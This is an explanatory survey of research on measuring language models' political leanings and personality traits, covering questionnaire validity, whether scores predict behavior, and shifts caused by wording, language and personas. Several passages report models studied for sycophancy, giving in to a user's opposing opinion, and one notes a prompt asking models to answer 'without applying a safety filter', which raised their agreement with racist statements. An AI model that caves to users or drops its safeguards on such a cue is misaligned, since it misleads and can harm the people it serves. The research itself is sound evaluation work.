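If supporters of a left-wing and a right-wing party get the same score, the test doesn't measure left and right. This check requires human respondents and is done for each item separately. If 80% of one party's supporters and 30% of the other's agree with a statement, the statement separates the two groups well. If the figures are 60% and 58%, it adds only noise, even if it sounds political. Tests built from election questionnaires have an advantage because candidates have already answered the items.

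With language models, researchers can also create the groups through training. Wachter and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B and ChatGPT 3.5 to represent distinct ideological positions. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado (2025) used LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, two models trained on politically slanted text.

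One of Rozado's measures counts party language. He collected 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats in the US Congress use far more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favor, such as "balanced budget". He then compared how often each phrase occurs in a model's texts with how often it occurs in each party's speeches:

score = distance from Democrats − distance from Republicans.

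A negative score means the model writes more like a Democrat. Rozado checked the measure by applying it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores correlated at 0.80 with the ratings of AllSides, a company that classifies outlets from left to right.

That shows the measure can put texts in roughly the right order, but not that a score of zero is neutral. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases, while RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones. Rozado suggests that phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than "fiscal year". If so, a text with no slant would score slightly to the left. The news articles can't show whether this happens, because a correlation stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount.

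### Do different tests of the same axis agree?

For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. He chose most of the tests by their rank in Google search results. Nearly all the tests placed the models left of center, so the lean is unlikely to come from a quirk of the Political Compass Test.

The Nolan Test was the exception, classifying most of the models as centrist. Both it and the World's Smallest Political Quiz have an economic and a personal axis. On the quiz, the models averaged 33 out of 100 on the economic axis, clearly left of the midpoint of 50, but on the Nolan Test their economic average did not differ significantly from the middle. Results on authority also differed between tests. The models scored as clearly libertarian on the Political Compass Test but showed no significant leaning on the corresponding axis of the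 Political Spectrum Quiz.

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked into this more closely with 26 newer models. They gave them the Political Compass Test and two other online questionnaires, 8Values and SapplyValues, and correlated the scores:

| Political Compass axis | Other test's axis | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Economic (8Values) | 0.92 |
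| Economic | Economic (SapplyValues) | 0.91 |
| Social | Authority (SapplyValues) | 0.03 |
| Social | Progressivism (SapplyValues) | 0.72 |

The economic axes of the Political Compass Test and the other test agree very well. The Political Compass Test's social axis is meant to run from libertarian to authoritarian, but it is almost unrelated to the other test's authority axis and follows cultural progressivism instead. A model that scores as "libertarian" on the Political Compass Test may just have progressive views on matters such as sex and religion.

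The exact figures call for some caution. Sakhawat and colleagues also report the last correlation as −0.64 before aligning the axes' directions, but reversing an axis should change only a correlation's sign, not its size. The published p-values would require nearly 70 data points, so the researchers probably counted some models more than once. One model, Llama 3 8B, does not fit the pattern. After it was trained to follow instructions, its Political Compass score moved 3.29 points towards the authoritarian pole, but its authority score on SapplyValues stayed the same and it became 2.19 points more progressive.

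Two tests can agree on which way models lean and still rank them differently. Faulborn and colleagues compared how the Political Compass Test and their World Values Survey items ranked 11 models, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.71 for economic issues and 0.60 for cultural issues. Assuming no ties, the two tests order about 8 of the 55 pairs of models differently on economic issues and about 11 on cultural issues. GPT-3.5 looked considerably more left-wing on the Political Compass Test than on the survey items.

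All of these comparisons are between questionnaires, which could share a fault. Rozado's later study compared four different methods on 20 chat models and six base models:

| Method | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Party phrases | Closer to Democrats | Slightly closer to Democrats |
| Political slant of policy recommendations | Mostly left | Mostly left, but generally milder |
| Tone towards 290 public figures | Warmer towards the left | Slightly warmer towards the left |
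| Three political tests | Left of center | Near the center |

For chat models, the agreement between methods is good evidence that the multiple-choice format alone doesn't produce the lean. But the methods are not fully independent, because the first three draw on the same collection of generated texts, and GPT-4o-mini judged both the slant of the recommendations and the tone towards public figures. If GPT-4o-mini misclassified some left-wing positions as neutral, or the reverse, both results would shift together.

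For base models, the questionnaires gave different results from the other methods. Rozado attributes the difference to base models' often incoherent answers, which pull their scores towards the center. A score near zero can therefore mean that the test failed. In his earlier study, which supports this explanation, the software that sorted answers into the allowed options agreed with his own reading 93% of the time for chat models but only 56% for base models.

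Rozado also combined the four methods into one ranking by standardizing each set of results and averaging them. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased chat model and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most biased. Standardizing expresses each model's score relative to the others, so the ranking no longer depends on where each method puts its neutral point. Rozado notes that a different mix of methods might produce a different order.

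## Do questionnaire scores predict what a model does?

Broad personality scores poorly predict how a model will behave in a specific task. Questions about that exact behavior predict it better, but mostly while the model's answers are still in its context. In politics, the largest comparison found no link between questionnaire scores and how models behaved in a practical task, though it included too few models to rule out a modest link.

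### What would count as prediction?

A score for agreeableness predicts behavior if, for example, models that score higher also give in more often when a user disagrees with them. If every model scores high and gives in often, the score doesn't help to tell them apart. Researchers can also look for a link within one model by changing its settings or instructions and checking whether its score and its behavior change together. Either link can exist without the other. A questionnaire could correctly pick out the most cautious of ten models even if small changes in that model's score were unrelated to its next decision.

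Personality tests don't predict people's behavior very well either. As Kocielnik, Han and colleagues note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behavior is rarely above about 0.20. A stated intention to do something specific correlates with doing it at about 0.47. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in behavior that the score accounts for, which is rarely more than about 4% for traits and is about 22% for intentions.

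Weak links are also hard to detect. A study needs about 194 independent respondents for an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.20, and about 34 for one of 0.47. The studies below compare at most 26 models. A null result across so few models is evidence against a strong link, but not against one of the size typical of personality tests of people.

### Do models behave as their personality scores suggest?

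Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and working towards goals. The models ranged from small versions of Llama and Qwen to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded. In separate conversations, the models did four tasks adapted from psychology:

- Risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some earn points and others lose them.
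- Implicit bias: it matches names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- Honesty: it answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again on review. The researchers check whether its confidence fits its accuracy and whether the two ratings agree.
- Sycophancy: it answers a moral dilemma, then sees a user's opposing opinion and answers again.

The researchers repeated everything under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and run. They then checked whether each trait was linked to each task in the same direction as in people, such as more self-regulation going with less risk-taking. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, but only 52% of those matched the human direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across all links, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the human direction most often, at 82%, followed by GPT-4o at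 68%. Only the Qwen result was significantly above chance, and with 12 models there is roughly a 26% probability that at least one would pass that test by luck.

A link between questionnaire scores and behavior can be useful even if it differs from the one found in people. If a model reliably took more risks whenever it reported more self-control, a tester could use its score to predict its behavior. Some links of this kind may exist, since 24% is well above the 5% expected by chance, but researchers would need to find them again in new runs.

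The design also produced little reliable variation in questionnaire scores. Kocielnik and colleagues later varied much the same settings and found that a model's Big Five scores in one session hardly correlated with its scores under the same settings in another (0.01 to 0.10). The small variations in a model's score were mostly noise, which can't predict behavior in a separate conversation.

Han and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by using prompts to change the traits. They then tested whether they could tell from a model's answers that it had received a prompt to be agreeable. In a typical version, an agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the model had received the prompt by about 52. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03. One of the three prompt wordings had a clearer but still small effect on sycophancy,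 with a factor of about 1.4. A prompt for self-regulation likewise changed the self-reports but not the number of cards the models turned over.

### Do models favor responses that fit their scores?

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, which are closer than card games to what most people ask chatbots for. Each query has five possible responses. In an earlier study, 681 people rated how close each response was to their own thinking and filled in questionnaires about themselves. A response counts as agreeable if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with the raters' agreeableness scores.

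The researchers measured how likely eight open models were to produce each response. A model's score for a trait is

score = average over queries of (average log-probability of the responses that express the trait).

They ranked the Big Five traits by this score and by the model's questionnaire answers, then correlated the two rankings. They did the same for ten basic values, such as benevolence and power. The table shows the averages over the eight models:

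| | Long and short questionnaire | Long questionnaire and response probabilities | Short questionnaire and response probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Big Five | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agree with each other much better than with the responses the models favor. For the Big Five, the correlations for single models range from −0.80 to 0.90, but these are unreliable because swapping two of the five traits in a ranking can change the correlation a lot.

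The method may also understate the agreement. It doesn't compare a response's probability with those of the other four responses to the same query, so a trait could rank low just because its responses are long or unusually worded. Song and colleagues corrected for length and still found the gap, but wording remains a possible cause. The responses are a weak measure even of people's values. The value a response expressed explained 8.4% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 2.3% by chance. It explained no more of the variation in the models' probabilities than would be expected by chance.

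Song and colleagues attribute the gap to how obvious it is what questionnaire items measure. An item about having a forgiving nature is plainly about agreeableness, while a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend is not. Models could usually tell which trait or value a questionnaire item measured, but could almost never do so for the replies. They scored 0.69 to 0.83 on the questionnaires and 0.09 on the replies, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and false matches.

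To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote the items. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when everyone else has run out of things to say. Rewriting the Big Five questionnaire reduced the share of variation in a model's answers that the trait explained from 49% to 24%. The drop for the values questionnaire was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and could be due to chance. Obvious wording therefore makes a model's personality look more coherent than it is. Response bias, which Meyer and colleagues found was behind most of the differences between models' answers, could further weaken the link between scores and behavior, because a habit of choosing high numbers has no equivalent in a written reply.

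### Were the questionnaires too general?

If broad traits barely predict what people do in a specific task, their failure to predict what models do is unsurprising. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore compared the Big Five with items about the exact behavior in each task. For example, a Big Five item is about whether the model is cautious, while a specific item is about whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in the task's card game. The specific items follow the theory of planned behavior, which holds that people's intentions are the most direct predictor of their actions.

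The researchers tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, on the four kinds of task that Han and colleagues used. The specific items came in two versions, each describing a different policy, such as relying on independent judgment or deferring to others when uncertain. The researchers counted behavior as a match if it fitted the policy in the items. They did not prompt the models to act consistently with their answers.

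| Task | Specific items, same conversation | Specific items, separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.03 |

In the same conversation, the specific items had an average correlation of 0.40 with behavior on the three tasks under deliberate control, close to the human figure for intentions. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07. The wording of the items matters, but being specific isn't always enough to predict behavior. Contreras's items about chatbot habits were also far more specific than the Big Five, yet they were only weakly related to the style readers saw.

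The negative correlation for implicit bias probably comes from the scoring. Suppose a model gives stereotyped answers 90% of the time, whatever items it has seen. Its behavior then matches a policy of avoiding bias 10% of the time and a policy of following intuition 90% of the time. If the model says it intends to avoid bias and not to follow its intuition, it states the stronger intention for the policy its behavior matches less, so the correlation is negative. Kocielnik and colleagues report that the models' bias hardly changed with the policy, which suggests that only the stated intentions changed. This explanation is simpler than their suggestion that models trained to reject bias may show more of it, much as people sometimes do when they try to suppress a prejudice.

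### Why does a shared conversation matter?

If a conversation already includes a model's statement that it relies on independent judgment, a reply that gives in to the user would be inconsistent with that statement. The model may then act consistently because the statement is in the conversation, rather than because the statement described a lasting tendency.

In the sycophancy test, models that had not seen a questionnaire gave in to the user in 55% of cases on average. They almost never gave in after items about independent judgment, and gave in 43% of the time after items about deferring. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which doesn't mention the task, lowered the rate to 17%. Asking a model about its independence can therefore suppress sycophancy, and someone who then tested the model in the same conversation could wrongly conclude that it never gives in.

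The questions may have this effect no matter how the model answers. To check, the researchers compared each model's answers and behavior under the two policies. If the answers matter, a larger change in stated intention should go with a larger change in behavior. This was true for risk-taking (0.46) but not for sycophancy (−0.02). The check doesn't work for honesty, because the two honesty policies aren't opposites.

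When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, questionnaire scores no longer predicted sycophancy and only weakly predicted risk-taking. The correlation for honesty remained at 0.53, but mostly because of three models with correlations between 0.86 and 0.97. Seven of the other eight were at 0.15 or below. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. Qwen3 235B had looked like one of the most consistent models in the shared conversation and had the best result in Han and colleagues' study, but its correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

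Replacing the varied settings with 30 character descriptions, such as a retired businessman or a youth pastor, generally made the models' self-reports more stable from one conversation to the next, but it didn't restore the link between self-reports and behavior for any model. Similarly, when Song and colleagues told models to answer as members of demographic groups, the models' questionnaire answers changed roughly as the values of real Europeans differ between those groups, but the probabilities of the models' responses did not.

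### Do political scores carry over to a political task?

Sakhawat and colleagues compared political questionnaires on 26 models and also had the models rate 1,063 news articles from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right). They checked the ratings against labels from Ground News, a news aggregator that combines three organizations' assessments of each outlet. The questionnaires had agreed closely on the models' economic positions, so any effect of these positions on how a model reads the news should show up in the ratings.

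On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points to the left of their labels, and 24 of the 26 erred in this direction. This does not necessarily confirm the left-leaning questionnaire scores, because a left-wing reader who saw neutral coverage as hostile would place articles too far to the right.

The models were also less accurate on right-leaning articles, with an average error of 1.61 points for articles labelled "right" and 1.01 for those labelled "left". Most of this gap could come from the overall shift. If models tend to place slanted articles too close to the center, a shift of 0.26 to the left would increase the errors on the right and reduce those on the left, creating a gap of about 0.52. Sakhawat and colleagues emphasize the extremes, where the models correctly identified 19% of far-left articles and only 2% of far-right ones, but the published counts imply that only three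 articles were far-left.

The questionnaire scores did not predict which models made which errors. For example, a model's economic score on the Political Compass Test was unrelated to the size of its errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.86). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most left-wing economic score (−6.5) and Grok 4 the most central (−0.4), yet Grok's ratings were 0.38 points to the left of the labels, while Gemini's were 0.21 points to the left.

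The result closest to significance (p = 0.066) linked culturally progressive scores to a smaller gap between errors on far-right and far-left articles. It is weak evidence because it depends on the same three far-left articles.

With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant. If the true value were 0.20, the study would have had about a one-in-six chance of detecting it. Nearly all the models also scored in the same quadrant, which makes any link harder to see. The study is good evidence against a strong link between scores and behavior on this task, but it can't rule out a weak one. It also doesn't cover other tasks, such as writing essays for opposite sides.

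Older evidence suggests that political training can affect how models perform practical tasks. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained four copies of RoBERTa, a small early language model, on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts. They then trained all the copies on the same examples to detect hate speech and misinformation.

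The copies' overall accuracy on one hate-speech dataset ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8%, but their scores differed more for particular target groups. The left-leaning Reddit copy scored 89.8 for hate speech against Black people and 85.1 for white people, while the right-leaning Reddit copy scored 88.0 and 86.9. Copies trained on left-leaning text were better at catching misinformation from right-leaning media, and vice versa.

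In this experiment, the training text could change both the political score and the behavior, but that doesn't mean a tester could predict the behavior from the score. Most of the copies' political scores moved only slightly, and differences between four copies of one old model are weak evidence of how today's chatbots differ.

### What can a questionnaire score be used for?

A model's answers to a questionnaire can matter in themselves, because a developer may not want its chatbot to express a party preference to users. A score can also show whether a persona prompt has changed how a model describes itself, or whether a new version answers differently from the last. Such a change is a good reason to test the model's behavior, but it doesn't show that the behavior has changed.

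Kocielnik and colleagues also suggest using self-reports to choose between models, but their evidence for this is weak. They tested eight links between Big Five traits and behavior across the 11 models. One was significant in the expected direction (models with higher neuroticism scores took fewer risks), one was significant in the opposite direction, and six were not significant.

Before using a questionnaire score to predict a behavior, a tester has to show that it does so for the models in question. The items should be about that behavior, and the model should do the behavioral task in a separate conversation. Once testers have built such a task, however, they can often run it instead of the questionnaire. Questionnaires are attractive mainly because they are cheap, but Kocielnik and colleagues' main experiment, with about 103,000 calls to 11 models, cost only about $200.

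## How much do results change with the prompt, the persona and the language?

The same model can get quite different scores on the same questionnaire. Rewording the prompt or translating the statements usually moves a Political Compass score by up to about three points on its 20-point scale, while telling a model to play a political role can move it by seven points or more. The shifts differ from model to model, so a tester can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount for French, for example.

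### How much of the variation comes from the prompt?

A score varies partly because the model answers by chance, so two runs of one prompt can differ, and partly because different prompts lead to different average scores. The law of total variance separates the two:

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance between the prompts' averages.

Suppose a tester scores "agree" as 1 and "disagree" as 0, and a model agrees with a statement in 45% of runs under one wording and 55% under another. The variance within each prompt is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The two averages are each 0.05 from their mean, so the variance between prompts is 0.05² = 0.0025. The total variance is 0.25, and 99% of it comes from chance differences between runs of the same prompt.

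At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely answer, so it always disagrees under the first wording and always agrees under the second. The variance within a prompt is now 0 and the variance between prompts is 0.5² = 0.25, so the total is the same but comes entirely from the wording. A tester who used only one wording would get the same answer every time and might conclude that the model has a firm view.

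Debevc and colleagues found much the same pattern in the larger models they tested. Lowering the temperature left the total variation roughly unchanged but made the scores more sensitive to the prompt, especially in the Qwen models. Repeating a prompt reduces only the chance part. With n randomly chosen prompts and m runs of each, the variance of the average score is

variance between prompts / n + variance within a prompt / (n × m).

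If many other wordings behaved like the two in the example, running 100 wordings once each would cut the variance of the average result from 0.25 to 0.0025, while running a single wording 100 times at temperature zero would leave it at 0.25.

### What did 300 versions of one test show?

Debevc and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models, four from the Gemma 3 family and four from the Qwen 3 family, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the language (14 options), the wording of the instruction, the introductory text, the labels and order of the answers, and whether the question or the options came first. Including the wordings for political roles, there are 134,400 possible combinations. They sampled 300 of these for each model, role and level of numerical precision, balanced so that each language appeared about 21 times. They read the answer probabilities instead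 of counting answers.

Language was one of the strongest influences and often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The instruction's wording and the answer format also moved scores. Putting the options before the question had less effect than language, and storing the weights at lower precision had the least effect for the larger models. Reminding a model that it was taking a political test moved most scores slightly towards the center.

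One introductory text told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". It had a much larger effect when models wrote an answer before choosing an option. Social scores moved towards the authoritarian pole by 0.59 to 3.12 points, while economic scores moved by at most 0.81. Agreement with statements supporting astrology and racial superiority rose by more than one step on the four-step scale.

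This looks more like a response bias than a political change. Most social items are authoritarian statements, while the economic items are evenly split, so a model that became more likely to agree with any statement would move a lot on the social axis and little on the economic one.

Writing an answer first may also change the score by itself. Compared with choosing directly, it moved models left by 0.65 points and towards the libertarian pole by 0.72 on average, though the models differed so much that the true average could be zero. When the Qwen models also reasoned before answering, the shifts were 1.91 and 1.54 points. These figures come from only 12 matching prompts per model. In a comparison of the Qwen models with and without reasoning, which had far more matching prompts, reasoning moved the economic score only 0.33 points left, so most of the 1.91-point shift is probably not due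 to reasoning.

### Can unrelated training change a political score?

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* tested four small open models with the ten prompt wordings that Röttger and colleagues had written, and varied temperature and two other settings that control how a model picks words. These settings hardly affected the average scores. The wording strongly affected economic scores and affected social scores less consistently.

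The researchers then trained the four models further on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarizing. This gives 16 comparisons for each type of dataset. Social scores changed significantly in 15 of the 16 comparisons after neutral training and in 13 after political training. Economic scores changed in 11 of 16 after either type of training.

People don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulas, so the researchers doubt that the test measures political bias in models. The score changes are a good reason to retest a model after any further training, but the argument against the test is weaker than it looks, because the analysis counts how often scores changed, not how far or in which direction. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* found that left-coded and right-coded training moved GPT-4.1's scores in opposite directions,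 which can be true even if neutral training also moves them somewhat. Statistical significance was also easy to reach, because each trained model contributed about 75 test results, many of which differed only in settings that hardly matter.

### Does a model have different politics in French?

Three languages were enough to change which of five models looked most left-wing in Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri's *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers used the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test, sent each statement in a separate request and ran everything four times. The table shows the economic scores:

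| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Every model is left of center in every language, and all are in the libertarian half of the social axis except GPT-3.5 in French. But the order of the models changes with the language. Of the ten possible pairs among the five models, four or five reverse their order between English and either of the other languages, depending on the axis.

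On the economic axis, all four reversals in the models' order between English and Spanish come from one model, Mistral Large, which is the least left-wing in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Some of the reversals on the social axis are between models with almost equal scores. In English, for example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.06 points apart, so their order may be due to chance.

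GPT-3.5 had the largest shift, moving 4.78 points to the right on the economic scale from English to French. This may be only because it answered less consistently in French, since inconsistent answers pull a score towards the center. Its answers to two French versions of the test correlated at 0.83, compared with at least 0.93 for the other models.

### What survives a new translation or a new test?

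A difference between the English and French scores might come from the translation rather than the language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore used the translation program DeepL to make new Spanish and French versions of the English original. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a handful of items, 12 kept their direction and still did not depend on so few items. The exception, Mistral Large's move to the left in Spanish, shrank from 1.72 to 1.19 points and now depended on a few items.

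The overall amount of reordering also stayed about the same, but some of the pairs that switched places were different. Adding the new Spanish shifts to the English scores makes five pairs switch places on the economic axis, including only three of the original four.

Rewording the questionnaire within each language changed the results more. The researchers used DeepL to translate all three versions into German and back. GPT-3.5 still scored 2.59 points further right in French than in English, but its 2.13-point shift to the right in Spanish disappeared. The other four models now all scored further left in Spanish than in English. This probably reflects a change in the English scores more than in the Spanish ones, because the rewording moved four models' English economic scores to the right by 0.91 to 2.47 points. Rewording a questionnaire in one language can therefore shift scores as much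 as switching languages.

On a second questionnaire, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large scored further left on the economic axis in Spanish than in English. Only Mistral Large had clearly done so on the Political Compass Test. GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish on the Political Compass Test did not reappear on the second test. There is therefore good evidence that language can change a score, but a particular shift, such as GPT-3.5 being more right-wing in Spanish, may apply to only one test.

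### Why do other studies find few differences between languages?

By contrast, Weeber and colleagues (2026), whose study Levy Yeyati and colleagues summarize, found negligible overall differences between languages. They gave models 239 statements from voting advice applications in German, English, French, Spanish and Italian. Answers differed on a few issues, such as environmental protection, which models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. When the researchers trained models towards a political side using only English text, the models' answers moved almost equally in all five languages.

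Both studies include English, French and Spanish, so the choice of languages can't fully explain the disagreement. Weeber and colleagues kept only the six of 15 models whose answers were robust enough, which removed the models most likely to change their answers for superficial reasons. Their test is also far longer than the Political Compass Test, where a few changed answers can move the economic score by points. Language may therefore have little effect on robust models tested with many items, at least among Western European languages.

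Debevc and colleagues found that language moved their models' scores, but a model playing a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to the left-libertarian quadrant than to the opposite one in all 14 languages. The shifts were about as large in Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian as in French and German. The researchers suggest that a model has largely the same picture of politics across languages, and that translation and differences in how it handles each language add small shifts.

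### English and Chinese prompts about the United States and China

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) used writing requests to test whether users get different texts in different languages, which questionnaire scores can't show. They grouped 13,374 news articles by topic and chose 30 issues that US media covered about China and 30 that Chinese media covered about the US. Combining these with 100 request templates from *IssueBench*, three framings and two languages gave 36,000 prompts per model. They compared six judge models on 500 texts labeled by people, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the generated texts from positive to negative.

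The table shows the share of positive texts minus the share of negative ones, in percentage points, calculated from the published results:

| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
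| Qwen-3 | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

On issues about China, all four models wrote more favorably in Chinese than in English, and three went from mostly negative to mostly positive. Even the Chinese models were negative on balance in English. On Xi Jinping's approach to governance, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English, but its most common stance in Chinese was supportive.

The results on US issues are less clear. Lim and Röttger conclude that prompting in Chinese makes models more critical of the US, and this holds on topics such as Taiwan and the South China Sea. Across all US issues, however, only the two Chinese models became more negative in Chinese, while the two American ones became more positive. These totals are also hard to interpret, because a positive text on some of the issues, such as closer cooperation between China and Russia against the US, is hardly pro-American.

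Averaged over all 60 issues in Lim and Röttger's study, switching the language changed the mix of stances slightly more than switching between American and Chinese models did. Language mattered more for many issues about China, while the model's origin mattered more for most issues about the US. Lim and Röttger suggest that Chinese and English training texts present these topics differently, but they can't separate the effect of the texts from other differences between developers.

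This is the best evidence that language changes what users receive, because the prompts resemble real requests and the shifts are far larger than most questionnaire shifts. The evidence comes from issues on which the two countries' media disagree sharply, so it may not apply to topics such as taxation.

### Does the task change the answer?

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* tested whether a model's preferences between countries, rather than between left and right, change with the task it is given. Five models chose which of two countries had, for instance, better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. They chose either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The comparisons covered 15 countries and six traits, and the researchers repeated each one 20 times per task in both orders.

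A model's choices on a trait differed significantly between two tasks in 37% of comparisons, far more than the 5% expected by chance. The comparisons covered every pair of tasks for each model and trait. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choices most often and the small Llama 3.1 8B least often. The task changed the results much more than paraphrasing or temperature did.

All five models ranked richer countries of the Global North relatively highest when the prompt mentioned no task, and countries of the Global South relatively highest when the task was a video script. A prompt without a task is therefore one more context, and its results may not be close to the average over the tasks people give a model.

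In a second experiment, the models chose between outcomes such as saving lives in different regions. The broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the implied exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated one life in one region as equal to two in another, a change of that size could make it equal to about five. A tester who wants to know how a model will behave in a news product should therefore test it on news articles.

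### How far can a persona move a model?

Political roles produce the largest shifts. In the experiment by Debevc and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 without a role, +6.94 as a supporter of free markets and −7.42 as a Marxist. Larger models shifted more than small ones, and the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, answered at chance level in every role.

Assigning a centrist role mostly made answers milder. Gemma 3 27B's share of "strongly" answers on economic items fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of its answers that leaned left fell only from 71% to 64%.

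The models failed most often when playing the left-wing authoritarian. Excluding the smallest model, 74% of the economic answers pointed left as requested, but only 48% of the social answers pointed towards the authoritarian pole, about what chance would give. Refusals don't explain this, because they made up fewer than one in a thousand answers. In one answer, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. This is a sensible way to play the role, since a communist can favor a one-party state and still reject racism. The models may have had less trouble playing an authoritarian than playing the kind of authoritarian this test was built to detect. The weak link between the test's social axis and another test's authority axis supports this explanation.

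*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* tested seven open models with 200,000 invented personas, such as a historian of Turkish journalism. Most answers stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant. Personas connected with history scored further left than average and those connected with business scored further right, mainly because of a few items, such as those on selling drinking water and land.

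The researchers then added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every persona. The right-authoritarian label moved the scores of the three largest models about 5 points right and 7 points towards the authoritarian pole. The left-libertarian label moved them only 0.9 to 1.8 points left and 1.9 to 2.4 points towards the libertarian pole. It moved three of the four small models right on the economic axis, one of them by 2.83 points. This may be because "libertarian" usually implies support for free markets in the United States.

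A persona can also change how much a model's answers depend on the language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested models under five Argentine political identities, such as Peronist. Qwen-2.5 showed no robust shifts between languages without an identity, but it did under four of the five.

### Can a model pick up a user's politics from examples?

A user rarely gives a chatbot a political label, but their messages may reveal their politics. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, compared direct instructions with such indirect cues. They asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom and measured how much each model's answers differed between a left-wing and a right-wing prompt.

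Most models' answers changed little with a political label in the system prompt or a list of positions on nine topics. The effect was larger, mainly on economic questions, when the user's message included example questions answered from one political side, and it grew with the number of examples.

This result needs correcting, however, because "yes" always stood for more freedom in these questions. When the researchers reversed the questions, most models moved in the opposite direction to the one expected. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar tests in training. A simpler explanation is that one set of examples made the models say "yes" more often whatever the question, though this wouldn't explain why the shifts also grew. When the researchers mixed both kinds of question, only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano adapted clearly on both axes and in all six languages tested.

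Llama 3.3 70B's answers hardly changed in English in this last experiment, yet it is one of the models that "right-authoritarian" personas shifted by 5 to 7 points. The tests differ, but the contrast suggests that a model can play a named role very well without adapting to political cues in a user's message.

### Does a shift under a persona reveal a leaning?

A persona prompt is an instruction, so a model that follows it mainly shows that it can answer as such a person would, not that its leaning has changed. Gemma 3 12B's score of −2.73 without a role is therefore better evidence of a leaning than its range of more than 14 points across personas, which shows what it can imitate.

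Models moved much further to the authoritarian right than to the libertarian left, but this difference may reflect how much room they had to move in each direction rather than a leaning. On a scale from −10 to 10, a model that starts at −4 can move only 6 points left but 14 points right. A test could allow for this by dividing each shift by the available room. If the "right" role moved the model 7 points and the "left" role moved it 3, both shifts would be half of what was possible. Even with this correction, an uneven result might come from an ambiguous label or from items that fit one role badly.

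Roles also affect some practical tasks much less than they affect questionnaire answers. When Debevc and colleagues had models detect hate speech, political roles typically changed the probability of a "hate" label by no more than 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another task, models judged whether each of a small set of 30 debate topics was positive or negative about its subject. Left-wing, right-wing, libertarian and authoritarian roles each lowered accuracy by about 0.1, and a centrist role lowered it by 0.03.

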